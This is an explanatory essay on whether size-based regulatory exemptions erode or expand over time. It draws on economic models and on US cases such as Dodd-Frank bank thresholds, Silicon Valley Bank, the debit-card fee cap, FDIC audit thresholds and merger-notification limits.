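# Do size-based regulatory exemptions erode or expand over time?

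## Size exemptions and the ways they change

Many laws contain size exemptions, which free small firms, quantities or projects from duties that larger ones must meet. The Americans with Disabilities Act, for instance, binds only employers with 15 or more workers. The threshold is the number at which the duties begin, and the metric is what that number measures, such as employees, sales, assets, tons of pollutant or kilograms of waste. An exemption erodes when fewer entities or less harm fall outside the rule, and expands when more do. Legislators usually set a threshold once, but the economy keeps changing, so an exemption can end up much larger or smaller than the one they voted for.

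The newest metric, from laws on artificial intelligence, is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate it from the hardware they use and how long it runs. Lawmakers use it as a rough stand-in for a model's capabilities, to identify frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. A relative threshold would instead be set in relation to the largest training run to date, and an entity-based threshold depends on the developer's revenue or research spending. Capability diffusion is a challenge for all of these thresholds. It is the spread of a given ability to more and smaller developers as it becomes cheaper to reproduce.

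### Why lawmakers exempt the small

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. A firm has to learn what the rule requires, design forms, train staff and perhaps buy equipment, which costs roughly the same for five employees as for five hundred. A company selling securities to the public must prepare essentially the same disclosure document whether it hopes to raise one million dollars or a hundred million.

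*Does Size Matter?* (Bradford, 2004) gives a simple model of when to exempt small entities. Applying a rule to an entity of size S costs F + aS, where F is the fixed cost and a is the extra cost per unit of size. The benefit is bS, because a rule against pollution or underpayment prevents more harm where there is more pollution or more payroll. Regulating the entity is a net loss when F + aS exceeds bS, or equivalently when S is smaller than F/(b − a). Suppose a pollution rule costs each firm $20,000 to set up and $100 for every ton it emits, and prevents $500 of damage per ton. The break-even size is 50 tons. A firm that emits 10 tons would spend $21,000 to prevent $5,000 of damage, so society is better off exempting it.

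Bradford's argument rests on the rule's net benefit and gives small firms no inherent claim to protection. In the model, the regulator applies the rule if a firm's harm outweighs the cost of compliance, even if the firm closes. The regulator also applies it if closing, or merging with a neighbor, would cost less than the harm. Bradford also counts the costs of the exemption itself. Agencies must draft and enforce the size threshold, firms must work out which side of it they are on, and some will rearrange their business to stay below it. Those costs lower the break-even size, sometimes to zero, so not every exemption is worthwhile.

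Estimates disagree on whether the smallest firms bear the heaviest burden, as fixed compliance costs would suggest. Bradford cites an estimate that firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal rules in 2000, about 60% more than larger firms. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, instead measure the share of the wage bill that goes to compliance tasks, using survey data on about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. That share peaks in firms of around 500 employees, where it is 47% above the smallest firms' and 18% above the largest firms'. They attribute the rise to lighter rules for small firms and the later fall to economies of scale. If so, exemptions already offset much of small firms' disadvantage, and the burden is heaviest for firms that have outgrown the exemptions but are not yet large enough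 to spread the cost.

Exemptions also help regulators by leaving them fewer small entities to inspect. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which rules on disputes between US employers and unions, has authority over almost every private firm. It began turning small cases away partly to save money, according to *Inflation and the NLRB* (Meltzer and LaLonde, 1980). In *An Economic Analysis of Business Exemptions from Public Policies*, Bruce (2022) observes that legislators often add exemptions to get a controversial bill passed. Since 1980, the Regulatory Flexibility Act has also required US agencies to consider small entities whenever they write rules through public notice and comment.

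### Small entities, large harm

In Bradford's model, the case for exempting small firms rests on the fixed cost of regulation alone, and a ton of pollution from a small plant does as much damage as a ton from a large one. The legal scholar Richard Pierce argued that small firms cause more than their share of the wrongs that regulation aims to prevent. Bradford replied that even then the benefit of regulating a firm shrinks to nothing as its size approaches zero, while the fixed cost does not, so some firms remain too small to be worth regulating. If Pierce is right, fewer firms fall into that group.

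The case for a size exemption assumes that harm approaches zero as an entity's size does. That is reasonable for wages or smoke, but not where a very small entity can do great damage. The benefit of regulating such an entity may exceed the fixed cost however small the entity is, in which case no exemption based on that measure of size makes sense. The choice of metric therefore matters. Bradford advises regulators to measure size along the dimension on which the benefits of the rule grow, such as tons for pollution and hours worked for a minimum wage, and to accept a proxy such as sales only when it tracks that dimension closely.

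Bradford mostly takes firm size as given, but in Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017), firms choose their output knowing where the threshold lies. The most efficient firms produce above it and comply, the least efficient produce below it, and those in between stop exactly at it, though they would otherwise have produced more. Raising the threshold has mixed effects, since a firm that drops down to the exempt level does more harm per unit but makes fewer units. Kaplow finds that the best policy can be no exemption, however expensive compliance is, because the expense drives out producers whose output does more harm than good. Exempt firms may also cause a disproportionate share of the harm simply because the exemption draws harmful activity toward them.

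A cliff is the jump in duties that an entity meets when it crosses a size threshold. For example, a US employer that hires its fiftieth worker can become subject to several laws at once. Bunching is an unusually large number of entities just below a threshold, a sign that they are avoiding it. Economists have looked for bunching in settings from French labor law to US securities law.

### Where the numbers come from

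Under Bradford's approach, lawmakers would set each threshold by estimating fixed costs and harm. Bruce, an economist at the University of Tennessee, reviewed prominent US exemptions and found that they had little in common and that none seemed to have a thorough justification.

| US rule | Who falls outside it |
|---|---|
| Civil Rights Act, Title VII (job discrimination) | Employers with fewer than 15 employees |
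| Family and Medical Leave Act | Employers with fewer than 50 employees |
| Affordable Care Act, employer insurance mandate | Employers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, outside audit of internal controls | Firms with less than $100 million in revenue |
| Payroll tax on the self-employed | People with less than $400 of self-employment income |

Bruce calls the system arbitrary, inconsistent and unfair, and proposes replacing it with a single test, profits per employee averaged over several years. Requirements would phase in gradually to soften the jump in obligations. A small but lucrative finance firm would lose exemptions under this test, and a large restaurant chain with thin margins might gain them. The proposal addresses a different question from Bradford's, because profit per employee measures what a firm can afford, and an unprofitable plant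 can pollute as much as a profitable one. For the history of exemptions, Bruce's finding matters more than the remedy, because it is hard to tell when a threshold has gone out of date if nobody recorded why it is 50 and not 40 or 80.

Since 1978, White House orders have required closer analysis of any US regulation with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, which in effect exempts smaller rules. In 2017 the Environmental Law Institute, a Washington research group, found that President Reagan's and President Clinton's orders had simply repeated the number in President Carter's.

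### Four ways an exemption changes

The most visible way a size exemption changes is when its threshold is amended. This may require a new statute, or the legislature may have delegated the power to an agency. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, used delegated power to widen the Sarbanes-Oxley audit exemption to firms with less than $100 million in revenue. A legislature can also let an agency move a threshold in only one direction. When Congress amended US labor law in 1959, it let the NLRB continue to decline small cases but forbade it to turn away any firm that met the thresholds in force on August 1 of that year, so the board could lower its thresholds but not raise them above that level.

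Under indexing, a formula adjusts the threshold automatically, most often for consumer prices. The Environmental Law Institute calculated that Carter's $100 million threshold would have grown to $363 million by 2017 if it had followed consumer prices, but to about $765 million by 2015 if it had kept pace with the size of the US economy. Either index would have kept inflation from eroding the threshold, but indexing to the size of the economy would have excused far more rules from review.

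Drift is a change in a rule's reach while its threshold stays the same. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, describe it as a general feature of American government, where blocking a revision is much easier than passing one. People who gain from drift only need to block an update, which draws less attention than proposing a change. Galvin and Hacker see this as the reason legislators try so hard to include indexing in the original law.

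Inflation is the most common cause of erosion in size exemptions. If a $50 million sales threshold stays fixed for 20 years while prices rise 3% a year, its real value falls to about $27.7 million. A firm that starts with $30 million in sales and does not grow in real terms would then report about $54 million and owe the full set of duties. The legislature would have to raise the threshold to about $90 million to keep the exemption at its original real level. Raising it to $75 million would look like an expansion, but the exemption would still be narrower than at the start.

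Inflation also eroded the NLRB's threshold for department stores, which was $500,000 in annual sales in 1959. Meltzer and LaLonde calculated that by 1978 this amount bought only what $225,000 had bought in 1959, so the smallest store under the board's jurisdiction was less than half as large in real terms. They found no mention of inflation in the debates that led Congress to lock in the standards. The board's public guide, *Jurisdictional Standards*, still lists the $500,000 threshold for retailers. This kind of erosion burdens regulators as well as small firms. *Bracket Creep at OIRA* (Legal Planet, 2022) argues that the White House office that reviews regulations was spending time on rules too minor to deserve it, which left less time for important ones.

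Inflation does not affect thresholds set in employees, kilograms or FLOP, but how much they exempt also changes over time. If production moves from large plants to small ones, an exemption set in tons per plant covers more of the pollution, even though the threshold and total pollution have stayed the same.

The last way is to keep the threshold and redefine what counts toward it, a change that a comparison of old and new dollar limits would miss. The US Small Business Administration decides which firms are small enough for federal help, such as contracts set aside for small businesses, and judges many of them by average annual receipts. *Small Business Size Standards* (2019), a final rule that followed an act of Congress, lengthened the averaging period from three years to five for most of the agency's programs. Suppose a firm in an industry with a $30 million limit had receipts over five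 years of $20 million, $24 million, $28 million, $32 million and $36 million. Its three-year average of $32 million is over the limit, but its five-year average of $28 million is under it, so the new method makes the firm small again. The House committee behind the change intended this effect. The agency pointed out that the effect reverses for firms whose receipts are falling, which can lose their small status sooner, and that smaller businesses might have to compete with the larger ones now kept in the category.

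### The number and its reach

Determining whether an exemption eroded or expanded requires two measurements. The first is the threshold, adjusted for inflation if it is in money. The second is the rule's reach, meaning the share of entities it covers and, separately, the share of the activity or harm it covers.

Those two shares can differ widely. If an industry has 1,000 firms, of which 900 emit 1 ton of a pollutant each and 100 emit 100 tons each, a 10-ton threshold exempts 90% of the firms but only about 8% of the emissions (900 of 10,900 tons). Small-business advocates and environmental regulators can therefore describe the same rule very differently and both be accurate. Raising the threshold from 10 tons to 50 would change nothing, because no firm emits an amount in that range, but raising it just past 100 would exempt every firm. The effect of changing a threshold depends on how many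 entities are near it and how much harm they cause.

Real economies are lopsided in the same way, though less neatly. In Bruce's figures for 2019, 94.4% of US workplaces with any employees had fewer than 50, and they employed 39.4% of the workers. A rule that exempts them covers only 5.6% of workplaces but 60.6% of employees. The gap also affects how inflation erodes an exemption. An NLRB official told Meltzer and LaLonde that between 1959 and 1972 the number of establishments within the board's yardsticks had grown faster than the number of employees. Inflation was bringing in small firms with few workers each, so the exemption eroded faster when measured by firms than by the people the law was meant to protect.

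## Large banks in the United States

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Congress wanted to prevent the failure of one large bank from dragging down the rest of the financial system. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to impose stricter rules on every bank holding company (a parent company that owns one or more banks) with $50 billion or more in assets. In 2017, about 40 holding companies met the threshold, in a country with some 5,000 banks.

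A bank with more than $50 billion in assets had to pass stress tests, in which the Fed projects the bank's losses in a severe recession and checks whether its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, would be enough to cover them. The bank also had to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to survive a rush of withdrawals. It had to write a "living will" for its own orderly closure, limit its exposure to any one borrower or trading partner, and appoint a chief risk officer.

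### Where the $50 billion came from

According to Zywicki's *Regulatory Tripwires* (2026), Congress never clearly explained why it set the threshold at $50 billion. The paper cites an account by Graham Steele, who later served in the Biden administration. In Steele's account, senators deliberately set the threshold low enough to include some banks whose failure would have done little damage, because they feared that a short list of the dangerous banks would show investors which ones the government would rescue.

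The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017), written for lawmakers debating a higher threshold, found no natural dividing line among the banks above and just below $50 billion. Each bank was only a little larger than the next, and banks of similar size differed in many other ways. The report still found a case for using size because it is easy to measure, hard to dispute, and correlated, though imperfectly, with complexity and ties to other firms.

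Dodd-Frank also let a council of regulators place financial companies other than banks under the Fed's stricter rules one at a time, after weighing their risks, instead of relying on a fixed size threshold. Zywicki asks why regulators could not judge banks the same way. Case-by-case decisions can fit the risk better, but the council's record suggests that they are vulnerable, because a company can fight each one in court and a new administration can reverse it. The council designated four companies (AIG, MetLife, Prudential Financial and GE Capital). A court threw out MetLife's designation, and the council withdrew the other three, in some cases after the company had shrunk or changed its business. By 2023 no company was still designated.

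### What the fixed line did as banks grew

*Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision* (Hou and Warusawitharana, 2018), a Federal Reserve staff note, examines whether inflation and growth were pushing more banks over the fixed thresholds. It compares the number and combined assets of bank holding companies in each size group at the end of 2009, 2013 and 2017. The number with $10–50 billion in assets grew substantially, as did their combined assets relative to the economy. The number above $50 billion did not grow. The combined assets of banks with $50–250 billion kept pace with the economy, while those of banks above $250 billion fell sharply relative to it.

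The exemption eroded at $10 billion, where a few duties began, but hardly at all at $50 billion, where most began. The economists offered two possible reasons: banks may have avoided crossing the larger threshold, and regulators had become stricter about large mergers.

To look for bunching, they compared, for each quarter, the number of companies up to 20% below a threshold with the number up to 20% above it. At $50 billion, the average ratio of companies below to companies above rose from 1.6 in 2003–2006 to 2.4 in 2015–2017. As a check, they did the same at $25 billion, where no important rule began, and the ratio stayed at 1.4. The result at $50 billion rests on very few banks, an average of 3.4 just below the threshold and 1.8 just above it, so one or two banks could change it a lot. The evidence at $10 billion is stronger.

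Hou and Warusawitharana suggested that regulators review thresholds periodically or index them to inflation. They also considered thresholds that combine several measures of risk, and duties that increase gradually with size, but warned that using several measures would make the rules harder to follow. Looking beyond Dodd-Frank, Labonte and Perkins (2021) found in *Over the Line* that bank rules took effect at many sizes between $48 million and $700 billion, and that most of the thresholds were not indexed. Mergers had also moved assets into larger banks, so the high thresholds covered a growing share of the industry's assets even where the number of banks above them did not rise.

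### The 2018 law and the 2019 tiers

In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion threshold through the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. Its supporters argued that regional banks making mortgages and small-business loans posed little threat to the financial system, and that the cost of crossing the threshold pushed these banks to merge.

The act freed banks with $50–100 billion in assets from most of the stricter rules. The rules still applied automatically to banks above $250 billion and to the global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), the eight US banks whose failure regulators consider most dangerous to the world economy. For banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, Congress kept a Fed-run stress test and let the Fed apply most of the stricter rules if it judged that they would promote financial stability or a bank's own soundness.

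The bank list that the Congressional Research Service published in 2017 gives a rough measure of the change in reach.

| Assets in June 2017 | Companies | Combined assets | Stricter rules after 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50–100 billion | 5 | $0.4 trillion (2%) | Mostly gone |
| $100–250 billion | 21 | $3.3 trillion (20%) | Mostly at the Fed's discretion |
| Over $250 billion | 12 | $12.6 trillion (77%) | Automatic |

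The count is approximate because State Street, with $238 billion, stayed in the automatic group as a G-SIB, and the US arms of foreign banks followed partly different rules. The automatic rules had covered 38 companies and now covered about a third of them, which still held more than three quarters of the assets. The outright exemption was tiny, and Congress mainly made the status of the 21 companies in the middle depend on the Fed.

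The Fed used that discretion in 2019 to lighten the rules. It sorted banks into four categories: G-SIBs in Category I, other banks above $700 billion in Category II, those above $250 billion in Category III, and those with $100–250 billion in Category IV. Large cross-border business could move a bank into a higher category. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (2023) describes the relief for Category IV banks. They no longer had to run their own stress tests, and the Fed tested them every two years instead of every year. Most were exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio, a rule on liquid assets. They could also exclude losses on unsold bonds from their capital figures. The 2018 law did not require the Fed to relax these standards.

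### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California grew quickly by taking deposits from technology companies. Its assets passed $50 billion in 2017, $100 billion in 2020 and $200 billion in 2021. A large share of the deposits exceeded the insured limit, so depositors had reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. SVB invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. For example, a ten-year bond paying 1.5% a year loses about a fifth of its market price if new bonds pay 4%.

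In March 2023 SVB announced that it would sell securities at a $1.8 billion loss and raise new capital. Depositors withdrew $40 billion the next day, and the bank failed. Two days later Signature Bank of New York failed, and regulators guaranteed every uninsured deposit at both banks to stop the run from spreading. The government treated both failures as a danger to the financial system, although supporters of the 2018 law had argued that banks of their size, below $250 billion, were unlikely to pose one.

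The Fed's own review, published in April 2023, found that SVB faced weaker standards on reaching $100 billion than it would have before 2019, and that the new tiers delayed closer supervision by at least three years. SVB's total assets passed $100 billion in December 2020, but the rules used a four-quarter average, which did not pass $100 billion until June 2021. Separate grace periods then delayed capital planning requirements until April 2022, liquidity rules until July 2022 and resolution planning until December 2022. The Fed's stress tests would have started in June 2024, fifteen months after the bank collapsed.

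Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, blamed both the 2018 law and the Fed's own policy choices for making supervision less effective. A Fed official told the Fed's inspector general that the board had taken the law as a message to reduce the burden on banks. Steele argued that the conflicting measures of size also contributed to the failure.

Defenders of the law reply that the old rules would have missed the problem, and the evidence on stress tests supports them. In the Fed's severe scenario for 2022, interest rates on government bonds fell and stayed very low, whereas SVB lost money because they rose. A bank full of long-term bonds would have looked safer in that test than it was. The Fed's review suggested that stress tests run by SVB itself might have revealed the risk, but it also described serious failings in SVB's risk management, so the bank could easily have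 run a poor test.

The liquidity rules give the critics more support. Under the pre-2018 version, SVB would have been $14 billion short of the required liquid assets in February 2023. Under the 2019 version, it would have complied even if the rule had already applied to it. An earlier warning could have forced SVB to change its practices, but would not by itself have given it enough cash to meet a $40 billion run. The Congressional Research Service notes that the liquidity ratio assumes slower withdrawals than SVB experienced. A capital rule that counted unrealized losses would have cut SVB's capital by $1.9 billion at the end of 2022 and still left it classed as well capitalized. Most of SVB's losses were on bonds it had labeled as held to maturity, which the rule would not have counted.

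Some rules that did apply to SVB also failed. The 2018 law kept the requirement to have a chief risk officer, yet SVB had no permanent one from April 2022 to January 2023. The review lists problems that supervisors noticed but did not make the bank fix. The 2018 law and the 2019 tiers probably did the most harm by delaying scrutiny of a bank that doubled in size within about a year. It is much less clear that any single rule they removed would have saved it.

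Whether Dodd-Frank's stricter rules applied to a bank depended partly on its legal form, and some other large banks escaped them altogether. Signature and First Republic, which failed later that spring, each had more than $100 billion in assets but no holding company, so the rules had never applied to them, even under the original $50 billion threshold. Zions, a bank in Utah, had given up its holding company in 2018, reportedly to avoid the rules.

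### After 2023: tighter proposals, then higher thresholds

Regulators responded by trying to tighten the rules again for the smaller of the large banks. In July 2023 they proposed making all banks with more than $100 billion in assets count unrealized gains and losses on certain securities in their capital, and applying two further capital requirements to Category IV banks. In August they proposed that every bank with $100 billion or more issue long-term debt that could absorb losses if it failed. The proposals included banks without holding companies. They needed no new statute, because the Fed still had the delegated power it had used to relax the rules in 2019. Critics said the plans paid too little attention to differences among banks.

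The July 2023 capital plan never took effect. Regulators had estimated that it would raise requirements by 16% across the affected companies. Under a revised version in 2024, the projected increase for G-SIBs was 9%. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, then prepared another version. It keeps one provision aimed at SVB's weakness, which would require large banks to count some unrealized gains and losses in their capital, phased in over five years, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Vice Chair for Supervision Outlines Proposals to Recalibrate Bank Capital Framework*. On December 1, 2026, Bowman told Congress that the Fed expected to finish its capital rules shortly.

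The thresholds may rise. In January 2026 Bowman proposed adjusting them for nominal GDP, the size of the economy without adjusting for inflation, Banking Dive reported. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had already indexed some of its thresholds in 2025. In December testimony, Bowman described a Fed proposal, still in development, to update its fixed dollar thresholds and index them every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Some of the Fed's thresholds had not changed in four decades.

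Reuters reported in September 2026 that the Fed was considering raising the $700 billion threshold to almost $1 trillion and, for some requirements, the $100 billion threshold to about $150 billion, according to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报) in *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026). Only Congress can change the stress tests that begin at $100 billion or the automatic rules above $250 billion. The Fed created the $700 billion threshold and the liquidity, reporting and capital-planning requirements at $100 billion, so it can change those without Congress. According to Walker (2026), in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, a review of the tiers could ease requirements for six banks, and American Express and Deutsche Bank's US arm would be among the main beneficiaries.

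Whether the Fed's plan restores an old exemption or widens it depends on the starting year. Zywicki puts inflation since 2010 at almost 50%, which would raise the original $50 billion threshold to about $75 billion. The current $100 billion threshold already exceeds that, and the proposed $150 billion would be twice the original in real terms. Nominal GDP has roughly doubled since 2010, so indexing the original threshold to the economy would put it close to today's $100 billion. The Fed's plan would start from the 2019 tiers, so it would add seven years of growth to the widening that Congress approved in 2018. The reported increases also do not follow one formula, since the top threshold would rise by about 37%, to $960 billion, and the bottom one by 50%.

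Banks say that crossing $100 billion in assets costs them tens of millions of dollars a year in staff, systems and reporting. Analysts expect higher thresholds to set off mergers among regional banks that had avoided growing. Critics of consolidation say that fewer, larger banks would mean less competition and more risk to the financial system.

Congress has moved more slowly. A package from House Financial Services Committee Chair French Hill and Representative Andy Barr would index asset thresholds to nominal GDP. In September 2026, Williams (2026) reported on a Senate indexing bill in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*. The $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion thresholds were all still in force as of early December 2026.

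### The $10 billion line for debit cards

When a shopper pays by debit card, the merchant's bank pays a fee to the bank that issued the card. The Durbin Amendment, a late addition to Dodd-Frank, required the Fed to cap those fees for banks with at least $10 billion in assets. Early versions set the threshold at $1 billion, but lawmakers raised it to win enough votes. Congress did not index the threshold or provide for a review, and has never changed it.

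Zywicki counts about 80 banks above $10 billion when the law passed and about 130 today. Roughly 24 of the added banks would still be below the threshold if it had risen with prices, so inflation accounts for about half of the increase, and real growth and mergers account for the rest. Indexing the threshold to consumer prices would have slowed the erosion of this exemption but not stopped it.

Banks that cross the same threshold also come under the supervision of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, and until the 2018 law they had to run their own stress tests. Banks avoided the threshold. Hou and Warusawitharana found that the average number of companies with $8–10 billion in assets rose from 10.5 in 2003–2006 to 22.6 in 2015–2017, while the number with $10–12 billion fell from 8.8 to 8.1. The average ratio of companies below the threshold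 to those above it rose from 1.2 to 3.3. These counts do not show which of the duties at $10 billion banks wanted to avoid. Hou and Warusawitharana also cite a study by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech that found no strategic avoidance of the threshold by banks subject to the debit-card cap. Those banks made up for the lost revenue by charging more on deposit accounts.

The cost estimates by the economists Alvero, Ando and Xiao, which Zywicki cites, are consistent with the bunching. Crossing $10 billion reduced a bank's annual profits by about 0.41%, compared with 0.11% at $50 billion, where the extra regulation cost about $4.2 million a year. The 0.41% estimate excludes lost card fees, which totaled between $6.5 billion and $9.4 billion a year across large banks.

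The count of 130 banks overstates how far the cap has spread, because some card business has moved to banks below the $10 billion asset threshold. Many financial technology companies offer accounts through partner banks, which hold the deposits and issue the cards. These companies choose partners below the threshold, whose fees are not capped, and add another when one gets close to it. The cap can therefore cover more banks every year while large and growing businesses earn uncapped fees. Zywicki does not estimate how much spending has moved this way. American Express and Discover also fall outside the cap, because they run their own networks and do not formally charge the fee it limits. Capital One bought Discover partly for its network.

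Zywicki has opposed the amendment since its early years, and the International Center for Law & Economics, which published the paper, takes money from companies with interests on both sides of such debates. The bank counts come from public Fed data, so they do not depend on his view of the policy. He argues more broadly that thresholds make banks manage their size instead of serving customers, and that each threshold attracts lobbying to move or keep it. He would repeal or reform some thresholds and index the rest.

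In May 2025 Representative Barr introduced the *Financial Institution Regulatory Tailoring Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which would raise four thresholds from $10 billion to $50 billion. These thresholds govern CFPB supervision, limits on banks trading for their own profit (the Volcker rule), a set of mortgage rules, and a simplified capital test for community banks. Adjusting for inflation would have raised $10 billion only to about $15 billion, so the bill would widen these exemptions far beyond their original size. It leaves the debit-card threshold at $10 billion, likely in part because retailers, who lobbied hard for the cap on debit-card fees, gain as more banks grow past that threshold.

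## Thresholds tied to an index: bank audits, mergers and online platforms

Indexing a threshold saves lawmakers from revising it repeatedly, as they did with the Dodd-Frank thresholds, but someone still has to choose the index and the starting value. US regulators adjust the thresholds in a bank audit rule for consumer prices and those in a merger law for the size of the economy. The European Union adjusts the threshold in a law on online platforms for population.

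### Bank audits and consumer prices

Since 1993 the FDIC has required larger banks to have an annual independent audit. Banks above a second threshold must also assess their internal controls (the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts) and have an outside accountant vouch for the assessment. Congress let the FDIC choose the thresholds as long as it exempted banks with less than $150 million in assets.

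The audit and internal-control thresholds both began at $500 million. In 2005 the FDIC raised the internal-control threshold to $1 billion and left the audit threshold unchanged. In 1993 about 1,000 of the country's 14,000 banks were above the audit threshold. By the end of 2024, 1,802 of 4,496 were, so the share of banks exempt from the audit requirement had fallen from about 93% to 60%.

In November 2025 the FDIC issued a final rule, *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, that raised and indexed both thresholds and updated several smaller dollar limits. Past inflation explains most of the increases, with one large exception.

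| FDIC threshold | Last set or reviewed | Old | New | Old amount adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit (bank's assets) | 1993 | $500 million | $1 billion | About $1.1 billion |
| Internal controls (bank's assets) | 2005 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Less than $1.9 billion |
| Disclosure of loans to bank insiders | 1997 | $5 million | $10 million | $9.9 million |
| Loss that bars a person from buying a failed bank's assets | 2000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $92,666 |

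The starting year for an inflation adjustment affects the result. The FDIC set the insider-loan threshold in 1979 but measured inflation from 1997, when it reviewed the threshold and kept it unchanged. Counting from 1979 would have produced a much higher figure.

The internal-controls threshold rose fivefold, although prices had risen only about 85% since 2000. The FDIC defended the increase on the grounds that the new threshold covers about 7% of banks, roughly the same share as in 1993 and after the 2005 change. But the number of banks has fallen by two-thirds since 1993, so 7% is now 297 banks, compared with about 600 after the 2005 change. To cover 600 banks, the threshold would have had to be between $1 billion, which 1,024 banks exceed, and $3 billion, which 420 exceed.

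The FDIC based the audit threshold on the number of banks instead, since about 1,000 are covered now, as in 1993. Had it used the 7% share there too, the audit threshold would also have been about $5 billion. Both requirements cover a larger share of the industry's assets than the original rule did. Banks above $1 billion hold 95% of assets and those above $5 billion hold 89%, compared with 75% for the banks covered in 1993. The FDIC could therefore find a precedent for a range of thresholds, depending on how it measured coverage.

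The rule exempted 778 banks from the audit requirement and 727 from the internal-controls requirement. Some will still have audits because of state law, stock-market rules or their own choice. In March 2025, 52% of the banks exempt from the audit requirement had an audit.

From October 2027 the FDIC will adjust the thresholds every two years, using the same consumer price index that the government uses to adjust Social Security benefits. If prices rise by more than 8% within the two years, it will adjust them early. It will not lower a threshold when prices fall, but it will calculate each adjustment from the same starting point, so a fall in prices delays the next increase. For example, if prices rose 10%, the audit threshold would go up to $1.1 billion. If prices then fell 6%, the threshold would stay at $1.1 billion until they were more than 10% above the starting point.

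Better Markets (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, agreed in a letter to the FDIC that inflation had extended the audit rule far beyond its original scope. It objected that ignoring deflation favors banks over the public, and asked for adjustments at least three years apart to reduce uncertainty. It also wanted the FDIC to consider a bank's lines of business and geographic spread, as the agency's definition of a community bank does. It warned that loosening rules for hundreds of banks at once could raise total risk.

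The FDIC replied that deflation is rare and that its formula would account for it later. Because every adjustment uses the same starting point, only a long period of falling prices would leave the thresholds much too high. The fivefold increase in the internal-controls threshold matters far more, but Better Markets did not single it out. Future adjustments will start from $5 billion, so indexing will preserve the whole increase, not just the part that inflation justified.

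Some banks asked the FDIC to index the thresholds to nominal GDP, as Bowman has proposed for the Fed's thresholds. Nominal GDP rose 299% over the three decades before the rule, while consumer prices rose 111%. A $500 million audit threshold indexed to GDP would have reached about $2 billion over that period. The FDIC answered that its rules target banks of a certain size, not a size relative to the economy, and that GDP figures swing with the business cycle and are often revised. It also rejected indexing to total bank assets, because growth at a few very large banks could raise the threshold for everyone else.

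### Merger notification and the size of the economy

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait up to 30 days before completing it. Congress required this in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 because courts found it hard to undo completed mergers. The government's case against El Paso Natural Gas for buying a potential rival lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. The act did not change which mergers are legal.

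The original merger notification threshold was $10–15 million, depending on the assets of the company being bought, and Congress left it unchanged for about 25 years. Companies filed 861 notifications in 1979, according to The Middle Market's *HSR Changes Sharpen Focus*. The FTC and Department of Justice (2001) counted 1,529 in fiscal 1991 and 4,926 in fiscal 2000. Inflation pushed smaller deals over the threshold, and a merger boom also increased filings.

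In 2000 Congress raised the merger notification threshold to $50 million, starting in 2001. Consumer prices had roughly tripled since 1976, so adjusting the original $15 million for inflation would have raised it to about $45 million. Notifications dropped to 1,187 in fiscal 2002, according to the FTC, although the end of the merger boom also contributed.

Congress also tied the threshold to gross national product (GNP), a measure of the economy's size close to GDP. The U.S. Code requires annual adjustments for GNP growth since the year that ended in September 2003. Mondaq's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Amendments* (2006) gives a threshold of $53.1 million for 2005, and the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) gives $133.9 million for February 2026. If the threshold had followed consumer prices since 2000, it would be about $93 million. The exemption has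 grown by more than 40% in real terms without another vote in Congress.

Many larger deals are exempt too. A deal worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million requires notification only if the companies' sales or assets are also large enough. Accounting rules often keep a company's internally developed patents and trade secrets off its balance sheet. A drug or software company can therefore sell for hundreds of millions of dollars and still be too small to trigger notification.

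Indexing the threshold to the economy has not kept the number of merger notifications constant. Companies reported 2,031 deals in fiscal 2024, about a quarter of them worth more than $1 billion, according to MLex's *US FTC, DOJ issue Fiscal Year 2024 Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* (2025).

### The mergers that no longer had to be reported

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) used the 2001 increase to test what firms do when an exemption suddenly widens. It covered more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011 and compared newly exempted deals with deals large enough to need notification throughout. Within each group, it compared mergers between companies in the same industry with all other mergers. If an economic upswing had caused more competitors to merge, such mergers should have become more common among the large deals too.

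Investigations of newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply in that group but not among the large deals. In the *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018), Wollmann estimates the increase at 324 mergers a year. The companies bought in those extra mergers over ten years had combined revenue of more than $50 billion. The estimates barely changed when Wollmann excluded software companies or deals above $150 million, which might be a poor comparison for small ones.

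The rise in mergers between competitors suggests that notification had been deterring them. If firms had kept making the same deals without reporting them, investigations would have fallen but the number of these mergers would not have grown. Lower paperwork costs do not explain the pattern well, because they should have encouraged other mergers just as much.

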